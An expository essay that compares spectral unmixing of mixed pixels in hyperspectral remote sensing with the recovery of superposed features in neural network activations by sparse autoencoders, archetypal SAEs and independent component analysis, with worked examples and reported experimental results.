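# What spectral unmixing in remote sensing teaches about disentangling superposed features in neural networks

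## Mixed pixels and superposed features: the two mixing models

Spectral unmixing is a set of remote sensing methods for working out which materials lie inside a single pixel of an image, and how much of the pixel each one covers, from the light recorded for that pixel. People use it to map minerals, monitor crops and survey cities. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what neural networks compute and how, face a problem of much the same form. At each step of its computation, a network produces a list of numbers. That list seems to be a sum of many contributions, one for each property of the input that the network represents, in a space too small to hold them separately. Researchers need to recover the individual contributions but can observe only their sum.

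Researchers have worked on the pixel version of the problem for more than three decades, according to *SWAN* (2025), a paper on one of the newer unmixing networks. That is long enough for a field to develop algorithms, ways of checking them, and a record of how they fail. How much of this is useful for neural networks depends on how alike the two problems are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, relate the network problem to sparse coding and compressed sensing, two older fields that study how to rebuild a signal from few parts or few measurements. The parallel with remote sensing is an inference from two separate literatures, not a result in either. It looks very strong on paper because both fields use nearly the same equation.

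### What adds up in a pixel

An ordinary camera stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. A hyperspectral camera, or imaging spectrometer, stores hundreds, one for each narrow band in a range of wavelengths that extends past the visible, according to a 2023 overview by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. *SWAN* gives the typical spectral resolution as 10 nanometres. The analyst corrects each value for the atmosphere and the strength of the sunlight to get a reflectance, the fraction of incoming light at that wavelength that the ground reflects. A pixel's reflectances together form its spectrum. Water, soil and leaves have quite different spectra, so a pixel that covers only one material is comparatively easy to identify.

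Many pixels cover several. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, give the reasons. The plainest is that the sensor's resolution is low, so that one pixel spans a patch of ground with, say, both trees and bare soil in it. Light may also bounce from a leaf to the soil before it reaches the sensor, and in some samples the grains of different materials lie so close together that every ray meets several of them. The linear mixing model deals with the plainest case only. Each ray touches one material and returns, the sensor adds up whatever arrives, and a material that covers twice the area contributes twice as much. In symbols,

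x = Ea + n.

The vector x holds the pixel's p reflectances, one per band. The matrix E has r columns, and each column is an endmember, the spectrum of one pure material. The vector a holds the abundances, the fractions of the pixel that the r materials cover, and n is noise. The abundances cannot be negative, because no material covers a negative area, and they must add up to 1, because the materials together cover the whole pixel. Rasti and colleagues illustrate the model with a satellite pixel that is 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree. They also point out that an abundance is a share of area, though it is often misread as a share of the amount of material. Where light scatters among several materials, as in mineral powders, the linear model fails and the analyst needs a nonlinear one.

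Chen and colleagues divide unmixing into three tasks: estimating the number of endmembers in the scene, finding their spectra, and estimating their abundances in every pixel. Blind unmixing methods find the spectra and abundances together, and autoencoder networks have become the dominant framework for this, according to *Hyperspectral Unmixing with 3D Convolutional Sparse Coding and Projected Simplex Volume Maximization* (2025). Other methods choose endmembers from a library of previously measured spectra. Overestimating or underestimating the number of endmembers can considerably affect the error of later steps, and Rasti and colleagues do not consider the number easy to estimate.

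With the endmembers in hand, estimating the abundances is close to school algebra. Take a sensor with only three bands, soil with the spectrum (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and grass with (0.1, 0.1, 0.5). A pixel that is 30% soil and 70% grass has the spectrum

0.3 × (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) + 0.7 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) = (0.13, 0.16, 0.47).

To recover the fractions from the spectrum, suppose the share of soil is s and the share of grass is 1 − s. Band one gives 0.1 + 0.1s = 0.13, so s = 0.3. Band two gives 0.1 + 0.2s = 0.16 and band three gives 0.5 − 0.1s = 0.47, and solving either one also yields s = 0.3. One equation is enough to find s, so the other two serve as a check. If band three had measured 0.40, its equation would have given s = 1 while the other two still gave 0.3, and the analyst would have had reason to suspect that the pixel contained something besides soil and grass. Real measurements contain noise,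 so the equations never agree exactly. A standard remedy, fully constrained least squares, finds the abundances that minimize the squared error while meeting both constraints.

The fractions are unique in general when the endmembers are affinely independent, meaning that the differences e₂ − e₁, …, eᵣ − e₁ are linearly independent. The noise-free pixels then lie in a simplex with the endmembers at its corners, which is a segment for two materials and a triangle for three. A simplex with r corners has r − 1 dimensions regardless of the number of bands, so the noise-free pixels of a scene with five materials and 200 bands lie in a four-dimensional simplex.

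If the endmembers are unknown, the solution is no longer unique. For example, if nobody has measured the soil, we could replace its spectrum with (0.25, 0.40, 0.35), which lies on the line from grass through soil, 1.5 times as far from grass as soil is. The same pixel is then exactly 20% this invented material and 80% grass. A thousand more pixels of soil and grass would not identify the true endmembers, because they all lie on the same line, and any pair of end points on that line that encloses them can reproduce them all. Choosing between the pairs requires a further assumption, and the geometric algorithms of remote sensing differ largely in which assumption they make.

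### What adds up in an activation vector

The network's counterpart of a pixel spectrum is an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each position in the text has a vector that passes up through the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which the model's components exchange information. The vector at one layer and one position is a list of m numbers, written h. Interpreting neurons one at a time often works poorly because a single neuron may respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the m-dimensional space that contains h.

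Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most of this work assumes. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as that the text mentions a dog. Each feature has a direction wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Wf.

This is the linear mixing model with different symbols and no noise term, but the reasons for believing it differ. Light from neighbouring patches of ground adds up at the detector because of physics. A transformer adds the outputs of its layers because its designers built it that way, but the design doesn't force *features* to add, so whether they do is an empirical question.

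*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a small direct test in which a vision network processed generated pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together. The sum of the elephant vector and the ball vector came close to the vector for the joint picture. Across ten such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the joint vector than the two separate vectors were to each other (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect. Ten examples with two objects each are weak evidence for a claim about everything a network represents. Barez and colleagues cite many counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly, and treat the linear view as an approximation that holds in some settings.

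A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more than m features in that space by using directions that overlap. This causes interference, because reading out one feature along its direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues studied when a trained network uses superposition despite this interference, with features they had made up so that they knew the right answer. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of feature values f to m numbers, h = Wf, and then rebuilt the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers had assigned to each feature.

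With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature always active, the trained network gave each of the five most important features a perpendicular direction and dropped the other fifteen. A variant without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity, but the ReLU network kept more than five features as they became rarer, beginning with pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. When five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, were represented in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Rarity helps because features that are seldom active together seldom interfere, and the ReLU removes the negative readings that a lone active feature produces on features pointing away from it by setting them to zero. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) is a later attempt to support these observations with theorems.

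It is unclear how far this describes real language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition was meant to explain, among other observations, why some neurons respond to unrelated things, but such neurons also appear in models with enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

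If superposition does occur, the directions and the strengths both have to come from the activation vectors alone, which makes the problem a blind one in the remote-sensing sense. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, whose development *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces to the toy models. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors from one layer of a bigger network. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, with the ReLU written in, it computes

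z = ReLU(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c,

and in the basic version training adjusts U, b, D and c so as to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)

small on average. The encoder, U with b and the ReLU, turns the activation vector into a code z of K non-negative numbers. The decoder adds up the K columns of D, the atoms, in the amounts that the code specifies, plus a constant offset c. The squared term rewards a faithful copy. The λ term charges for every unit of code, so an atom stays at zero unless it earns its cost in accuracy. The atoms have length 1, since otherwise training could dodge the charge by stretching the atoms and shrinking the code. Some later designs drop the charge and simply keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

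K is a number that the researcher picks, usually far above m. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) links each of the two assumptions to a part of the formula. The weighted sum in the decoder reflects the assumption that features are directions, and K > m reflects the assumption of superposition. Training tests neither assumption, since an SAE returns a reconstruction whether or not the network fits the model. Nor does K show how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million atoms, of which roughly 12 million were in use. They also cite a warning from the release of Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, that 30 million atoms would not establish that there are 30 million features.

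### Where the two models part

| | Hyperspectral scene | Network layer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | pixel spectrum x, one reflectance for each of p bands | activation vector h, one number for each of m dimensions |
| Parts | endmembers, the columns of E | feature directions, the columns of W; an SAE's atoms are estimates of them |
| Weights | abundances a | feature strengths f; an SAE's code z is an estimate of them |
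| Constraints on the weights | non-negative, sum to 1 | in an SAE, non-negative and mostly zero, with no fixed sum |
| Number of parts | r, usually far below p | d, unknown, and above m if the layer is in superposition |
| Remainder | noise n | reconstruction error h − ĥ |
| Nature of a part | spectrum of a physical substance | disputed |

The remainders match less well than the table suggests. The model treats a pixel's remainder, n, as random. But Shi and colleagues report that a simple regression on the activation vector can predict part of an SAE's error, so some of that error is structure the dictionary missed.

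The counts do the most damage to the analogy. A scene has few endmembers and hundreds of bands, so equations outnumber unknowns, as they did with soil and grass. In a superposed layer the unknowns outnumber the equations. Even a researcher who knew every feature direction exactly could not, in general, compute the strengths from the activation vector. For a pixel the hard part is finding E, and once E is there the abundances follow; for a layer both steps are hard. (Remote sensing meets the overcomplete problem too, when the analyst works from a library that holds more spectra than the sensor has bands.)

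Three features in a plane are enough to show the difficulty. Elhage and colleagues expected an equilateral triangle to be the best arrangement for three equal, rare features, so let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Then w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the code (1, 1, 0) produces the activation w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. The code (2, 2, 1) produces the same activation, since 2w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = −2w₃ + w₃ = −w₃. Adding the same amount t to all three strengths never changes the activation, so every activation vector belongs to a family of codes, f + t(1, 1, 1). Shi and colleagues point to the extreme case, in which all three features are equally active and the activation is zero. The activation is also zero when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. A different layout would not help, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. This layout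 already has the least total squared overlap possible for three unit directions in a plane.

Now suppose we know that the strengths add up to 2. Moving along the family by t changes the sum by 3t, so only one code has the right total. For example, (1, 1, 0) sums to 2, while (2, 2, 1) sums to 5. An analyst with three endmembers is in the same position. The three materials also occupy only a plane, since r − 1 is 2, but their fractions are unique because they sum to one. The analyst can therefore recover the abundances from the same triangle that leaves the network's code undetermined.

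SAEs need more than a sum-to-one constraint. The constraint suits pixels because a pixel has a fixed area to divide among its materials, but a sentence can have few properties or many, faint or strong, with no fixed total. Even if the total were known, it would add only one equation. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues had 400 features and 30 dimensions, which leaves at least 370 independent ways to change the code without changing the activation vector, and knowing the sum would remove one of them.

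SAEs rely on sparsity instead. Among the non-negative codes in the family, (1, 1, 0) has the fewest active entries and the smallest total, so it incurs the lowest penalty, 2λ compared with 5λ for (2, 2, 1). Choosing it assumes that the network uses its features sparsely. If the true code was (2, 2, 1), the choice is wrong, and the reconstruction can't reveal the error because it is equally good for both codes. Non-negativity matters as well. If negative strengths were allowed, the sparsest code in the family would be (0, 0, −1), which has only one active feature.

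An SAE's encoder applies one matrix, an offset and a ReLU, rather than searching the family for its sparsest member. The toy model's readout, ReLU(Wᵀh) without the offset, is exact on the triangle when only one feature is active. But given the activation from (1, 1, 0), it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), the right features at half their strength.

The last row of the table concerns what there is to find. An endmember is the spectrum of a substance that someone can collect and measure. Even so, Rasti and colleagues call unmixing subjective. Brick is an endmember to someone mapping buildings, but a mixture of clay, sand and concrete to someone who cares what bricks are made of. The analyst has to choose a level of description, but at either level the materials exist outside the image and an answer can be plainly wrong.

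Features have no such backing. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to give a satisfactory definition. They considered three and, without insisting on it, wrote with one in mind, that a feature is whatever a large enough model would represent with its own neuron. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that allows curves as well as directions. For them, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and influences the associated behaviour. The choice of definition matters for cases like the one Shi and colleagues describe, in which language models represent the months of the year on a circle. One group of researchers treats the circle as a single two-dimensional feature, while another has produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

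This uncertainty makes some errors hard to recognise. When an SAE merges two correlated properties into one atom, it may have failed to separate two features, or the network itself may merge them. Shi and colleagues note that telling which is the case requires evidence about the network's own representation, beyond reconstruction quality. If an unmixing algorithm merged two kinds of soil, someone could check by taking samples of both.

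## Taking the purest pixels as the parts: vertex search and archetypal autoencoders

The scene of soil and grass had too many solutions, because any two spectra far enough apart on the right line could reproduce every pixel. Suppose one pixel contains only soil and another only grass. Those two pixels are the end points of the data, and an analyst who assumes such pixels exist can pick them out. The pure-pixel assumption is that every endmember has at least one pixel to itself. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) describes the algorithms that rely on it as probably the most widely used in linear unmixing, perhaps because they need little computation and are easy to understand.

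### Three ways to find a corner

With enough different mixtures, the noise-free pixels fill a simplex whose corners are the endmembers. The corners are the only points in the simplex that are not averages of other points in it.

Vertex-search algorithms exploit a consequence of this. Choose any direction v and score each pixel by v·x. Without noise, a pixel is a weighted average of endmembers, so its score is

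v·x = a₁(v·e₁) + a₂(v·e₂) + … + aᵣ(v·eᵣ),

the same weighted average of the endmembers' scores. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. Whatever the direction, then, no mixture outscores the best endmember, and if the scene contains pure pixels, one of them comes out on top.

The pixel purity index (PPI) applies this with many random directions, called skewers. After a transform that reduces dimensionality and improves the signal-to-noise ratio, it projects all the pixels onto each skewer and counts how often each pixel lands at an extreme. Sharp corners score higher than blunt ones. In a triangle, a corner with angle θ is highest in (180° − θ)/360° of directions, which is 46% for a 15° corner and only 8% for a 150° corner. A material whose spectrum is nearly a mixture of the others therefore gets a low count and is easy to overlook when there is noise. The index also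 only ranks pixels, so someone still has to decide how many different materials the high-scoring pixels represent.

N-FINDR looks for all r corners together. In r − 1 dimensions, the simplex with corners at r chosen pixels has the volume

|det[e₂ − e₁, …, eᵣ − e₁]| / (r − 1)!,

where the e's are now the chosen pixels. The algorithm starts from some choice, swaps one corner at a time for another pixel, keeps the swap if the volume grows, and stops when no swap helps. The pure pixels give the largest volume for a simple reason. If the chosen pixels have abundance vectors a₁, …, aᵣ, their simplex has |det[a₁, …, aᵣ]| times the volume of the true one. For columns of non-negative numbers that each sum to 1, this factor never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only when each column consists of a single 1 in a different place, which means that the r pixels are pure and all different.

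*Vertex component analysis* (Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias, 2005) introduced a method of the same name, VCA, that finds the corners one at a time. Suppose it has already picked the grass pixel, (0.1, 0.1, 0.5). It then chooses a direction perpendicular to that spectrum, such as v = (5, 0, −1), along which grass scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Soil, (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A pixel with a soil share of s scores 0.6s, so the pixel with the highest score has the most soil. With more materials, VCA repeats this step, each time choosing a direction perpendicular to every endmember found so far and adding the most extreme pixel to the list, until it has r endmembers. It chooses each direction at random from those permitted, so two runs on noisy data can return different pixels. VCA is very fast. *Polyhedral Unmixing* (Bottenmuller, Decencière and Dokladal, 2026) reports that it took 0.03 seconds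 on Samson, a 95 by 95 pixel scene of soil, trees and water, while one of the neural networks tested took more than five minutes.

### Missing corners and false ones

Rasti and colleagues warn that in real scenes some endmembers often have no pure pixel. If the purest soil pixel is 80% soil and 20% grass, a vertex search returns that mixture as "soil", and a pixel that is really 40% soil then appears to be 50%, even though the reconstruction is still perfect. With three materials, if the purest pixels contain 80% of one and 10% of each of the others, the largest triangle N-FINDR can find has 49% of the area of the true one.

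Rasti and colleagues tested the effect of missing pure pixels on simulated scenes. They measured error by the spectral angle, which is the angle between the estimated and true spectra, treated as vectors. VCA was off by an average of 0.53° in a scene of nine materials with pure pixels, and by 4.70° in a scene of six materials without them. The second error is larger than the 4.44° between the two closest spectra in one of the libraries they used, which contained 240 material spectra. NMF-QMV, which fits a small simplex around the data and doesn't need its corners to be pixels, was off by only 0.45° on the scene without pure pixels.

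Faulty pixels cause a different problem. All three algorithms select extreme pixels, so they can select one that is extreme only because of a faulty reading in one band. Since the analyst fixes r in advance, that pixel takes a place that should have gone to a material. In VCA, every later direction must also be perpendicular to it. Reducing the dimensions beforehand removes some outliers. Other methods give more weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours, on the assumption that a patch of pure material usually covers more than one pixel.

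Some extremes are real but unwanted. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (Garrett, Vishnu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the Urban scene with six labelled materials, and most of them returned shadows where the labels had metal. Shadows are in the picture, and very dark pixels lie at the edge of the data, so an algorithm cannot determine from the geometry alone that the analyst is not interested in them.

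### Averages of pixels

Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman proposed in 1994, is a softer version of pixel picking. Each endmember has to be a weighted average of pixels. If Y is the matrix whose columns are the pixels, then

E = YB,  Y ≈ YBA,

where the columns of B and of the abundance matrix A are non-negative and sum to 1. When each column of B contains a single 1, the endmembers are individual pixels again. Otherwise several nearly pure pixels can share the job, so the noise in any one of them matters less. The endmembers can't leave the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the pixels, so the method is no help when pure pixels are missing. On the simulated scene without them, a recent version called EDAA was off by 4.82°, about as much as VCA.

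A relaxed form that Rasti and colleagues describe allows each endmember to be scaled by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where δ is small. EDAA instead addresses the fitting problem's many local solutions. It runs from several starting points and keeps the result with a small residual and endmembers that are not too alike.

On real scenes archetypal analysis does better than that simulation would suggest. In the tests by Bottenmuller and colleagues, EDAA's average spectral angle was 1.6° on Samson and 2.8° on another small scene, Jasper Ridge, second both times to their own new method. VCA's was 5.7° and 20.5°. On the six-material Urban scene EDAA fell to fifth of nine methods, at 11.9°, with the metal spectrum about 26° off. (Garrett and colleagues write that EDAA alone found all six Urban materials, but their own count has it missing two.)

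Garrett and colleagues compared methods more broadly, on eight sets of labels with 36 endmembers in total. They counted an endmember as missed when a method's spectral angle was more than 10° above the best one. Methods whose endmembers had to be pixels, or averages of pixels, missed between one and nine. All the unrestricted methods missed at least ten, and NMF-QMV, which was so accurate on the simulated scene, missed 22. But Garrett and colleagues point out that all the restricted methods also had some strategy for escaping bad local solutions. Most of the labels are also a human analyst's reading of the scene, not a measurement. Still, the results suggest that staying close to real pixels protects against errors that are more common in practice than a missing corner. This protection isn't guaranteed in every scene. EDAA missed seven endmembers, and four of them were among the nine in the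 two laboratory scenes.

### The archetypal SAE

Restricting atoms to averages of real activations was also meant to make an SAE's dictionary depend less on the random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. If the data and the assumptions determined the dictionary, the seed would make little difference. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that it makes a large difference. They trained each SAE four times on the activations of vision networks, changing only the seed. To compare two dictionaries, they matched the atoms one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. An average of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same.

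For SAEs that keep a fixed number of active atoms (TopK SAEs), trained on the vision network DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.542. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive a change of seed and unrelated ones replace the other half. But the average would be the same if every atom had turned by 57°, so it alone doesn't show that any concept survived intact. In one of their examples, the second most important atom for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its counterpart in another.

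According to Brzozowski and Chung, whose ablation is described below, Paulo and Belrose and Song and colleagues had independently measured the same instability. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty do, while Song and colleagues found that they depend on it less. Fel and colleagues' results, which include a score of 0.710 for the SAE with a sparsity penalty, agree with Paulo and Belrose's.

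Their remedy is archetypal analysis with an SAE's encoder. Let A now stand for the matrix whose n rows are activation vectors, and let the atoms be the rows of D. The archetypal SAE requires

D = WA,

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. This is E = YB with rows and columns exchanged. But an SAE's code, unlike a set of abundances, has no fixed total, so its reconstructions can leave the hull and go anywhere in the cone of the data, meaning all sums of activation vectors with non-negative weights.

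With more than a hundred million activation vectors, W would be far too large to train. Fel and colleagues replaced A with a much smaller matrix C of 32,000 centroids from k-means, an algorithm that divides points into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. In the relaxed version,

D = WC + Λ,

each atom may also move away from the hull by a small vector, a row of Λ, whose length a parameter δ limits. The stretching that the relaxed method in remote sensing allows would be pointless here, because the code can already make an atom's contribution as large as it needs to be.

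On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.927 for stability. It explained 89.3% of the variance in the activations, almost the same as the ordinary TopK SAE's 89.5%. Older factorization methods were just as stable but explained only 55% to 67%. The archetypal SAE's atoms were also much closer to real data, with an average similarity of 0.94 between an atom and the nearest activation vector, compared with 0.45 for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues note that a method that takes its atoms directly from the data would score exactly 1 on this measure. Like remote sensing researchers, they call the assumption behind such a method the pure-pixel assumption.

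### The shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for those stability scores. The archetypal runs all started with the same dictionary, because W starts as the identity matrix, which makes D = C at the first step, and C is the same set of k-means centroids in every run. The runs differed in their encoders and in the order of the data. The ordinary SAEs, by contrast, started from different random dictionaries. The agreement between the archetypal runs at the end of training could therefore mean that the constraint had led them to the same solution, or only that they had never moved far apart.

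To tell these apart, Brzozowski and Chung used the example code that Fel and colleagues had published, which runs on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They added a condition in which an ordinary SAE starts from the k-means centroids and is then trained without constraint. They repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The distances below are one minus the average cosine similarity of the matched atoms, so a lower distance means the atoms are more alike. R² is the fraction of variance explained.

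| | DINOv2: distance between runs | DINOv2: R² | Pythia-160m: distance between runs | Pythia-160m: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start accounts for all of the improvement and more. With the same start, the archetypal constraint left the runs further apart than no constraint did, and it made the reconstruction worse. (An archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off gave exactly the numbers in the last row, as it had to, because it is then the same model.)

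This leaves open whether the constraint would bring runs together if they began apart. Brzozowski and Chung tested that on Pythia-160m with 4,096 atoms, 20 of them active at each position, and tracked the distance between two runs over 50 million tokens (word fragments). This time they measured the distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, without one-to-one matching. The archetypal runs, now with random weights, began about 0.88 apart and finished about 0.35 apart. Ordinary SAEs with random starts finished about 0.17 apart. The archetypal runs therefore converged, but at roughly half the rate of the ordinary ones.

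Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they used one set of hyperparameters, a single image class and a single layer of one language model, and that longer training might change the ranking. They also ran the random-start test only on the language model, whereas Fel and colleagues made their claim about vision networks, using far more training data. Still, the ablation shows that the original comparison can't support the claim that the constraint makes SAEs stable. Brzozowski and Chung say they make no claim about the method's wider value, and the ablation doesn't address the other evidence for archetypal SAEs. For example, Fel and colleagues checked how well atoms line up with the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. With 32,000 atoms on the network ConvNeXt, the average best match was 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for a relaxed archetypal one. Archetypal SAEs were also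 better at separating objects in synthetic collages.

The same problem arises in remote sensing. Rasti and colleagues report that blind unmixing methods are so sensitive to their starting point that they are always initialized with endmembers extracted by a geometric algorithm. This is a sensible way to get a good answer, but if two runs start from the same VCA endmembers, their agreement is weak evidence that the image determines the result. An analyst who wants that evidence should follow Brzozowski and Chung by starting the runs far apart and plotting the distance between them during training.

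They found a second problem with the measure itself. Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin, so vectors that share a large average all point roughly the same way, even if they differ in other respects. For instance, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they are exact opposites. The k-means centroids had an average pairwise similarity of 0.362 on Pythia-160m and 0.298 on DINOv2, and subtracting the mean activation brought both to about zero. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized the data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software. They centred the data in their own experiments, so this problem doesn't affect the numbers in the table.

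The spectral angle has the same weakness because it is computed from the same cosine. An error of a few degrees can be larger than it sounds. Reflectances are never negative, so no two spectra can be more than 90° apart, and the soil and grass in the running example are only 27° apart.

### Does a layer contain pure pixels?

The counterpart of a pure pixel would be an activation vector with only one active feature. Brzozowski and Chung's SAEs used 20 atoms at every position, and Fel and colleagues' comparison used codes with about 200 of 2,000 concepts active. The researchers chose these settings, so they don't show how many features a network really uses at once, but they give a sense of how rare pure activations might be. If a layer has 4,096 features, each active independently, with 20 active on average, the chance that exactly one is active is about 4 in 100 million. In 50 million tokens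 we would expect about two pure activations, far fewer than one for each of the 4,096 features.

Real features don't switch on independently, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Fel and colleagues' measurements offer a rough check. A TopK atom had an average similarity of 0.45 to its nearest activation vector, so even in its purest example, an atom typically accounted for about a fifth of the activation's squared length. This low similarity could mean that the atoms are correct but the features almost never appear alone, or that the atoms have drifted away from anything the network represents, which is what worries Fel and colleagues. Because either explanation fits, a score close to 1 is not in itself a sign of a better dictionary.

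Even a feature that does appear alone need not be a corner of the hull. In the pentagon from the toy models, five features share two dimensions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Feature 1 alone, at full strength, gives a vector of length 1. Adding its two neighbours at full strength gives a vector in the same direction that is 1.62 times as long. If the data include all combinations, the hull has ten corners, each a sum of two or three features at full strength, and all five pure activations lie inside it. Pure pixels are corners because abundances sum to 1, so adding one material means removing another. Activations have no such limit, so a vertex search would return the moments when several features were strong together.

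Centring activations removes the remaining geometric constraint on the direction of archetypal atoms. Subtracting the mean from every pixel only moves the simplex, and its corners are still the endmembers. Subtracting the mean from activations puts the origin inside their hull, so the hull contains a short enough vector in every direction within the subspace the data occupy. An archetypal atom can then point in any of those directions as long as it is short, and the code can make up for the length. Fel and colleagues say the constraint rules out directions unrelated to the data. That can be true of uncentred activations, but on centred ones the constraint limits only the length of the atoms, and the worse reconstruction on Pythia-160m presumably comes from that limit or from how it affects training.

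On the other hand, a direction that never appears alone may still be recoverable, because other features can cancel out in an average. If the features are independent, then

(mean of h when feature 1 is active) − (mean of all h)

is an exact multiple of w₁, even if feature 1 always has company. The average that reveals the direction sits in the interior of the hull, a long way from any corner. This may be part of why k-means worked best when Fel and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the candidate points C. The other four included three outlier detectors and a search for the corners of the hull in ten dimensions, which is the closest of the five to what remote sensing does.

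If feature 2 tends to accompany feature 1, averaging gives a direction tilted towards w₂. If the two always occur together in the same proportion, no amount of data will separate them. Averaging also requires knowing which activations contain feature 1, and a k-means cluster is only a guess at that.

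## When no pure pixel exists: the smallest enclosing simplex

Averaging recovers a direction if the features are independent and we know which activations contain which feature. Independent component analysis (ICA), a general method for separating mixed signals, also needs independence but doesn't need those labels. It doesn't need pure pixels either, so it seems suited to scenes in which every pixel is a mixture.

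ICA relies on the fact that a sum of independent quantities looks more like a bell curve, or Gaussian, than the quantities themselves do. Excess kurtosis is one measure of the difference, and it is high when a quantity takes extreme values more often than a Gaussian quantity would. The sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution has a quarter of the excess kurtosis of each one. The unmixed quantities should therefore lie along the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. ICA first centres the data and stretches them until the variance is the same in every direction. This step, called whitening, makes the directions of the independent components perpendicular, so ICA only has to find a rotation. The best-known algorithm, FastICA, searches for the rotation that makes the components as non-Gaussian as possible.

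### Independence in pixels and in activations

A hyperspectral scene has many more bands than endmembers, which suits ICA well. *Deep Deterministic Independent Component Analysis for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2022) describes unmixing as an undercomplete ICA problem for this reason.

The trouble is the sum-to-one constraint. Where one material covers more of a pixel, the others have to cover less, so the abundances can't be independent. To see how strong the dependence is, suppose that all r abundances have the same variance σ² and that every pair has the same covariance c. Their sum is always 1, so its variance is zero:

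rσ² + r(r − 1)c = 0.

The correlation between any two abundances, c/σ², is then −1/(r − 1), which weakens as the number of materials r grows but never reaches zero. It is −1 for two materials, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten.

If a scene contains three materials and its pixels evenly fill the triangle whose corners are the pure materials, whitening makes that triangle equilateral. Each material's share then grows fastest toward its own corner, and these three directions are 120° apart. ICA returns two perpendicular axes, so it can line up with at most one of the three materials.

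Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias (2005), in *Does independent component analysis play a role in unmixing hyperspectral data?*, tested ICA on simulated and real mixtures by minimizing the mutual information between the estimated abundances, which is zero only when they are independent. They found that ICA always got some endmembers wrong. To address this, they proposed ranking ICA's outputs by how likely each was to be correct. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* likewise concludes that the dependence between abundances compromises ICA for hyperspectral data.

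This objection doesn't apply to networks, because feature strengths have no fixed total. Features may still be dependent for other reasons, for example because words about money tend to appear together, but they don't have to be.

ICA nevertheless had a poor reputation in interpretability. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) attributes this partly to software. Earlier comparisons used a standard FastICA program, which often fails to converge on language-model activations because a few of them are extremely long vectors. Liu and Han scaled every activation to length 1 before whitening. With a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, this raised the number of layers with a usable result from 2 to 8 out of 12. Accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised the number to 10.

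Liu and Han then compared ICA with publicly released SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In one test, a simple classifier had to recognize a category of text, such as world news, from only the few components or atoms that best separated it from other categories. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance. In another test, they deleted the components or atoms most associated with a category and checked whether this impaired that category's classifier more than the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or moderate number were deleted, and the SAEs caught up as the number grew. Liu and Han cite a warning that this second score is sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

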